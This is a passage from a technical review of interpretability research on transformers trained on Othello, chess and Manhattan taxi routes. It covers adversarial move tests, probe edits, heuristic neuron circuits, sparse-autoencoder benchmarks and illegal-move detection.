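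Detours give clearer evidence against the championship model. In this test, Vafa and colleagues replaced the model's chosen move with another legal one, with a set probability at each turn, and let the game continue. The table shows the share of games in which the model made no illegal move when the replacement moves were chosen at random.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Championship | Synthetic |
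|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 66% | 99% |
| 10% | 5% | 97% |
| 50% | 1% | 99% |

Results were similar when the replacement was the legal move to which the model assigned the lowest probability. A preference for good moves cannot explain these failures, because the model's own replies were illegal. The championship model can apparently finish a legal game only while the game follows familiar sequences of moves, although the test does not show whether the model stops representing the board correctly or fails to use a correct representation.

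### Adversarial games of chess

Detours take the model into unfamiliar positions but don't target its particular weaknesses. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) built a more aggressive opponent for chess models. It plays only legal moves, and at each turn it chooses the one that leads the model to give the highest probability to an illegal reply. The attack succeeds if the model eventually makes an illegal move.

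One study trained 24 models on six sets of random or high-quality games, using four training methods, and attacked each model from 1,000 openings. It counted a model as sound only if the model's chosen move was legal after every possible legal sequence. None of the models was sound, including those that made legal moves more than 99.7% of the time on ordinary test games.

With standard next-move training, the attack succeeded in 97% of games against the model trained on 10 million random games, but in only about 39% against the one trained on 16 million Lichess games. This seems to reverse the result from Othello, but the Lichess model relied on familiar positions. When each game began with 30 random moves per player, the attack's success rate rose to 86%.

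Many of the models became unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the limit for their training games, so some failures have more to do with length than with the board. Against the chess models, always playing the least likely legal move was about as effective as playing at random, so the detours that the synthetic Othello model handled may have been a fairly mild test. An adversary that searches for moves that provoke illegal replies would be a harder test.

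Balogh and Jelasity also doubt that the board found by probes causes the models' moves. Another of their attacks was designed to make the probe's board as wrong as possible, but it was often no better at producing illegal moves than letting the model play against itself. When it did produce one, the model had usually played a move that was illegal even on the probe's board. For the standard models trained on the three largest datasets, only 14% to 19% of these illegal moves would have been legal on that board.

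This evidence conflicts with Karvonen's successful edits less than it seems. Balogh and Jelasity's probes read the last layer, where the network has almost finished computing its move, and they label pieces as white or black rather than "mine" or "yours". Karvonen's edits worked best in the middle layers and much less well in the last one. A network could use its representation of the board in earlier layers and still carry a trace of it in the last layer that no longer affects the move.

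### What an Othello model carries over to new tasks

A network that represented Othello games as boards should easily learn other facts about boards. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this by training Othello models further on small artificial tasks, each of which gave every board a random label of 0 or 1. They then checked whether a model gave the same label to different move lists that led to the same board, and different labels to lists that led to different boards.

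Training the transformer on Othello first left its score for treating equal boards alike at 0.70 and lowered its score for telling different boards apart from 0.84 to 0.62. Four other types of network improved on the first score but also got worse on the second.

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the models were grouping boards by their legal moves. Two boards can have the same legal moves on the current turn but differ in the colour of a disc that may matter later. All five types of network were more likely to give two different boards the same label if the boards allowed the same moves. When the researchers trained models to output the whole board, the predicted board was often wrong but still had the right legal moves.

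These results give reason to doubt that the network naturally relies on the board to learn something new, but they are weaker evidence that it doesn't represent the board. A random label for an entire board is a difficult function of 64 squares, and a network that represents every square could still learn the label from other information in its activations. Vafa and colleagues also report a legal-move rate of roughly 90% for their Othello models, well below that of Li and colleagues' synthetic model.

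### A faithful map behind faulty routes

In their 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues also trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, and the most detailed reply to these behavioural tests concerns those models. The best one, trained on random routes, almost always predicted a legal turn but scored only 0.50 for compression. When the researchers reconstructed a street map from its routes, the result contained impossible streets, and they concluded that the model had not recovered the real map.

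Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map in the same model's activations. For 99.6% of intersections, they could detect the taxi's presence from the activations at least 90% of the time. Linear probes also identified which intersection each turn would lead to in 89% of held-out cases. To test whether the model used this map, they edited the taxi's position on it to an intersection next to the destination. The model then chose the correct final turn in 93% of 200 sampled cases, compared with 8% for edits that used random intersections.

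They traced the failures to how the model represents its position. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping directions in a small part of its activation space. Long rides that are still far from their destination were rare in training, and on these rides the signal for the current intersection weakens and the signal for another can become stronger. The model then makes a turn that would be legal at that other intersection but not at the current one.

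This also explains many of the failures in the compression test. Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection, and the activations identified the correct intersection for both routes in every pair. Yet 94 pairs failed the test because the continuations led into the difficult long rides. Moving the destination farther away while keeping the initial routes the same lowered the compression score from 0.98 to 0.17. The test did not separate whether the model represented its current position correctly from whether it could keep track of its position later.

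This model also represents intersections with the same legal turns by similar directions, much as the Othello models tended to group boards with the same legal moves. But this model has an accurate map as well, and the grouping makes its mistakes less harmful. When it confuses two intersections, a turn that is legal at the wrong one is often legal at the right one too.

The reply does not show that every model that fails a behavioural test has an accurate internal representation. Strengthening the correct position signal raised the compression score only from 0.52 to 0.69. In the models trained on shortest routes, which had done worse on the original tests, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably decode fewer than a fifth of the intersections. The championship Othello model could resemble either case, and its failures after detours are not enough to tell which.

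## Tracing how the board is computed and grading the tools that trace it

Edits show that the synthetic Othello-GPT uses its internal board, but they do not explain how its eight layers compute the board from a list of up to 59 moves. Researchers have traced parts of this computation to individual attention heads and neurons. Since they already know much of what the network represents, they also use it to measure how much of this an interpretability tool can find.

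### Empty squares and flipped discs

The network's easiest task is to work out which squares are empty, since it only has to check whether a square's token appears in the list. Nanda and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layer do this by copying information about each move to later positions. For a head *h* and a move *m*, they write the copied information as

$$\text{PLAYED}_h(m) = \text{Emb}(m)\,V_h\,O_h.$$

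Here Emb(*m*) is the move's initial vector, and *V<sub>h</sub>* and *O<sub>h</sub>* are the matrices the head uses to read and write information. If the copied vector represents "someone has played here", it should point away from the probe's direction for "empty". The average cosine similarity between the two over the 60 playable squares was −0.86, where −1 means exactly opposite. A linear probe's accuracy at separating empty from occupied squares also rose from 76.8% before the first attention heads to 98.9% immediately after them.

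Some heads attend only to moves by the player whose turn it is, and others only to the opponent's, by selecting every second position in the move list. This fits the relative encoding, because a head can mark a disc as "mine" or "yours" without computing whether it is black or white.

Flips are harder to compute. The activations contain a linear "flipped" feature for the discs that the latest move turned over, and Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network uses it. They subtracted the "flipped" direction for one of these discs from the activations, then compared the predictions with the legal moves on a board where that disc had not flipped. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 1.69 to 0.49. The feature therefore affects the predictions, but editing a disc's colour directly works better, leaving about 0.1 errors.

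Othello-GPT has too few layers to compute the board by applying each move's flips in turn, so the "flipped" feature must be part of some other procedure.

### Legal moves before the board

If Othello-GPT worked out the board first and then read the legal moves from it, the board should be complete in an earlier layer than the moves. Nanda and colleagues checked this by finding the first layer at which their probes got all 64 squares right. They also applied the network's final conversion step after every layer to find the first layer at which the top predictions were exactly the legal moves.

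From about move 30, the legal moves were often correct before the board was, and this became more common as the game went on. The pattern remained when the researchers required only 90% of the board to be correct, or only the squares that make each move legal. This suggests that the network isn't just ignoring squares that don't matter.

They suspect that the network uses shortcuts late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. It might, for example, combine "empty" with a feature for being surrounded by discs. Board edits still change the predictions at this stage, so the network relies at least partly on the board. The shortcuts may supply a first guess that later layers refine.

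### The "bag of heuristics"

In 2024, Jennifer Lin and colleagues proposed that Othello-GPT also uses shortcuts before the endgame. In their account, it computes the whole board with many independent rules, each of which covers a small area and is often but not always right. They called this a "bag of heuristics".

Their main example is a neuron in layer 1, counting from 0 to 7. If the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, the neuron pushes the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is correct when the discs on B4 and C4 are trapped between A4 and another of the opponent's discs on D4.

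But the rule doesn't check who owns the discs. Suppose B4, C4 and D4 all belong to the player now to move, E4 is empty, and A4 was legal because it trapped discs in another direction. Nothing in this line flips, but the neuron still pushes all three squares towards "yours". When the rule misfires, the network takes longer to settle B4 and C4, but later layers correct them.

Lin and colleagues saw similar reversals across many games, with the probability that a square was "yours" rising and falling from layer to layer. A network that adds up many fallible rules should behave this way. The researchers also found neurons that respond mainly to the move number, which is a useful clue because edge and corner squares are rarely legal early in the game.

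Their evidence on legal moves is more systematic. There are 1,036 patterns that can make a move legal, each consisting of an empty square, a line of opposing discs and one of the player's own discs. In 76 of them, the empty square is one of the four central squares, where nobody can ever play.

The researchers treated each neuron as a detector that is "on" when its activation exceeds a threshold. One neuron could respond to several patterns, provided that they all made the same move legal. They scored the detectors with F1, which combines precision and recall:

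$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Precision is how often one of a neuron's patterns is present when the neuron is on. Recall is how often the neuron is on when one of its patterns is present. F1 is high only if both are high, so a neuron that is always on doesn't score well. In layers 4 to 6, neurons tied to a single move matched 75.2% of the patterns with an F1 above 0.99. With a looser threshold of 0.9, neurons matched 90.6%.

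To test whether these neurons affect the predictions, Lin and colleagues switched them off one at a time. In layers 3 to 6, this lowered the probability of the neuron's move by an average of 1.5 percentage points and changed the probabilities of other moves by only 0.03 points. The effect is specific but small, possibly because several neurons support the same move. In layer 7, switching off a neuron raised the probability of its move by about 15 points. Lin and colleagues think these neurons lower the probability of moves that earlier layers have made too likely, since training on random games rewards equal probabilities for all legal moves.

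Their best guess was that Othello-GPT has only the heuristics, but they could not rule out that it also contains a single compact algorithm. The word "heuristic" fits the A4 rule better than the pattern neurons, because the A4 rule gives wrong answers in ordinary positions, while a neuron that detects a legal-move pattern almost perfectly carries out one case of Othello's actual rule for legal moves.

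### Can a list of local rules be an algorithm?

Some readers accepted these observations but disputed the conclusion. They pointed out that parallel computation can look like a collection of unrelated checks even when it implements an algorithm. For example, each part of a circuit that adds two numbers in a fixed number of steps performs a simple logical operation that doesn't look like addition. Similarly, an ordinary program for finding legal Othello moves would loop over the squares and directions, but if a computer ran all those checks at once, there would be only local checks and no loop.

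On this view, a short description should be able to generate the whole list of rules. The pattern neurons nearly meet this standard, because one sentence defines all 1,036 patterns. It is much less clear that any short description generates the rules for computing the board, such as the one for A4.

Another reply is that the transformer architecture limits how the network can compute the board. Which discs a move flips depends on who owned them beforehand, and that depends on earlier flips. But an attention head can read only what earlier positions had computed by the same depth. If the board is complete only after layer 5, the computation for move 20 cannot use the finished board for move 19 until layer 6, but its own board should already be complete by then.

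The network therefore has to work from unfinished boards, and one way to do that is to use rules that are probably right. If this reply is correct, a bag of heuristics could be close to the best design available to an eight-layer transformer, so finding one would not show that training had missed a better algorithm.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* cites 2025 work by Jim Maar, who identified "flip" circuits that carry changes of ownership across moves. These less local circuits are some evidence that the model does not compute the board with heuristics alone, though local rules could operate alongside them.

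### Searching for rules automatically

The same paper, from November 2025, replaces the search for individual examples with an automated one. The researchers trained a decision tree for each MLP neuron to predict its activation from facts about the game. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether D1 is "yours", and each path through it can be written as a rule. The questions could cover the contents of any square, the latest move and the discs it flipped, with at most four on any path.

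In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. When the researchers replaced such neurons with their trees across whole layers, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they removed the neurons or fixed them at their average values, accuracy fell sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6.

Different patterns can make the same move legal, which allowed a finer test. For each square, the researchers switched off the neurons whose trees matched one pattern, such as a diagonal. They then compared positions where that pattern made the move legal with positions where a control pattern did. The table gives results for the 48 squares outside the central four-by-four block.

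| Effect on the move's probability | Matching pattern | Control pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop, in percentage points | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| Fell below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% of cases |
| Fell below 1% of its original value | 7.7% of cases | 0.8% of cases |

The trees evidently identify neurons that help implement particular rules. But the move usually kept much of its probability, which the researchers take as a sign that other mechanisms also contribute. Some of that remaining probability may come from rules the trees could not express, since four questions cannot capture a pattern that depends on five squares.

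The researchers also tested whether the network keeps a second copy of the board. They removed their probe's directions from the layer-5 activations and trained a new linear probe on what was left. The new probe was 33% accurate, no better than chance among three options, so whatever rules compute the board appear to produce only one linear representation of it.

*Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026) argues that single neurons are the wrong unit of analysis because one neuron can take part in several unrelated computations. Zhang trained a smaller transformer on six-by-six Othello and replaced each MLP with a transcoder, a network that imitates the MLP using a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. This replacement hardly changed the model's legal-move accuracy. Decision trees matched 58.1% of transcoder features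 in layer 0 with an F1 above 0.99, but only 1.8% in layer 5.

This trend is the opposite of the one in the larger model, where the rule-based neurons are concentrated in layers 5 and 6. The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because they differ in network size, the unit they analyse and the standard they set. Zhang also found that the list of game facts available to the trees could not adequately describe 13% to 20% of features. A low score may therefore mean that the researcher has not thought of the right concept.

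Chess poses a different problem from Othello because its notation usually omits the square a piece moved from. *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations* (Mei, 2025) proposes an algorithm by which a transformer trained on chess games computes the board.

### Grading sparse autoencoders on a known board

Probes and decision trees find only properties that researchers have already thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders learn without labels and might find others. An SAE approximates an activation vector *x* as

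$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i.$$

Each *d<sub>i</sub>* is a direction in activation space, *f<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) is the strength of that feature, and *b* is a constant vector. Training rewards an accurate approximation and penalises active features, so most strengths are zero for any given input. An SAE trained on an ordinary language model is hard to evaluate because nobody has a list of the features it should find. With a board-game model, researchers can at least check whether the SAE's features represent the state of the board.

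The first SAE results were poor. In early 2024, Robert Huben and colleagues trained an SAE with 1,024 features on their own version of Othello-GPT and looked for single features that could detect one state of one square. They scored these features with AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Linear probes exceeded 0.9 for 180 of the 192 combinations of square and state, but SAE features did so for only 9, all for empty squares. Changing the SAE and using an earlier layer raised the count to 33. Their model was also weaker than the original, with an illegal-move rate of about 5%.

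Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained more than 500 SAEs for each game and graded them in two ways. Their coverage metric, like the earlier test, asks whether single features match single facts about the board. For a set *G* of such facts, it is

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\max_{i,t} F_1(\phi_{i,t};\,g),$$

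where φ<sub>*i,t*</sub> treats feature *i* as "on" when it exceeds a fraction *t* of its maximum strength. Each fact gets the F1 of its best detector, and coverage is the average.

Board reconstruction instead measures how well the features reveal the board when taken together. For each feature, the researchers used 1,000 games to list every fact about the board that was true at least 95% of the time when the feature was on. On another 1,000 games, they combined the facts listed for all active features and compared the resulting board with the real one, again using F1. A feature that is on only when a knight stands on f3 and a bishop on g4 would be useful here but score poorly on coverage, because it misses most positions with a knight on f3.

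| Best score | SAE, random network | SAE, trained network | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The high reconstruction scores show that SAEs capture much more of the board than the count of 9 suggested. They probably spread it over features that stand for combinations of squares. Training favors such features because using one feature for a common arrangement incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than using several for its parts. But SAEs recover less of the board than linear probes do, so they leave out some of the information in the activations.

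*From States to Dynamics* points out that the evaluation software for Othello coverage averages over 192 facts but scores only the 128 that concern occupied squares, so coverage cannot exceed 0.667. If that limit applies to the published SAE score of 0.52, the SAE reached 78% of the maximum. The probe's score of 0.99 is above the limit, so the two scores may not be on the same scale.

The coverage and reconstruction metrics can reveal differences that older measures miss. SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 features looked equally good on the older measures of sparsity and accuracy, but the larger ones scored better on both newer metrics. But the metrics don't separate every design. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) introduced SAEs with nested dictionaries, whose best scores on the board-game tests were close to those of four other designs.

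Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit in that researchers choose the facts on the list. An SAE gets no credit for a real feature that nobody listed, and it may lose points for failing to find a concept the network doesn't use. Square contents are a fairly safe choice in Othello because probes and edits support them independently. The case is weaker for the strategic concepts on the chess list, such as pins. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) favors SAEs over linear probes on Othello-GPT, arguing that probes mainly pick up whatever helps with classification, while SAEs separate the features more cleanly. A score based on matching labelled squares cannot settle that disagreement.

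Known board states are still useful as a basic check on an SAE before researchers use it. *Playing Dumb* (2026) trained SAEs on Maia-2, a chess model that imitates players of different strengths, and tested them against 93 labelled concepts, including 64 for the locations of pieces. The paper includes this test because an SAE can reconstruct activations well without capturing anything about chess.

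### Detecting illegal moves

Because the rules are known too, researchers can insert illegal moves into a game and test whether a tool detects them. *From States to Dynamics* first measured how often Othello-GPT makes illegal moves on its own. The researchers generated 1,000 games by sampling each move from the model's probabilities instead of always taking the most probable move. They estimate that the cumulative chance of an illegal move reaches 7.1% by move 58, but this estimate averages only over games that are still legal. Of all the games, 11.5% contained an illegal move, which is a risk of about 0.2% per move over 58 moves.

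The study's label-free detector relies on the finding that illegal moves tend to shift the activation vector less than legal ones. It compares the length of each shift with the usual length at that point in legal games, then measures any drop from the four shifts before the suspect move to the four that start with it, so it needs a few later moves to give a score. It did best on moves that trap no discs, with an AUROC of 0.76, but reached only 0.60 on moves onto occupied squares.

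The researchers then measured shifts in the feature strengths of eight types of SAE instead of in the raw activations. Several types improved the detector, and the best, a Gated SAE, raised its overall AUROC from 0.68 to about 0.75. A Gated SAE decides which features are active separately from how strong they are. Neither the SAE nor the detector is trained on examples of illegal moves, but the researchers needed such examples to identify the best type. A linear probe trained on labelled moves reached 0.94, so the activations contain much more information about legality than the label-free detector extracts.
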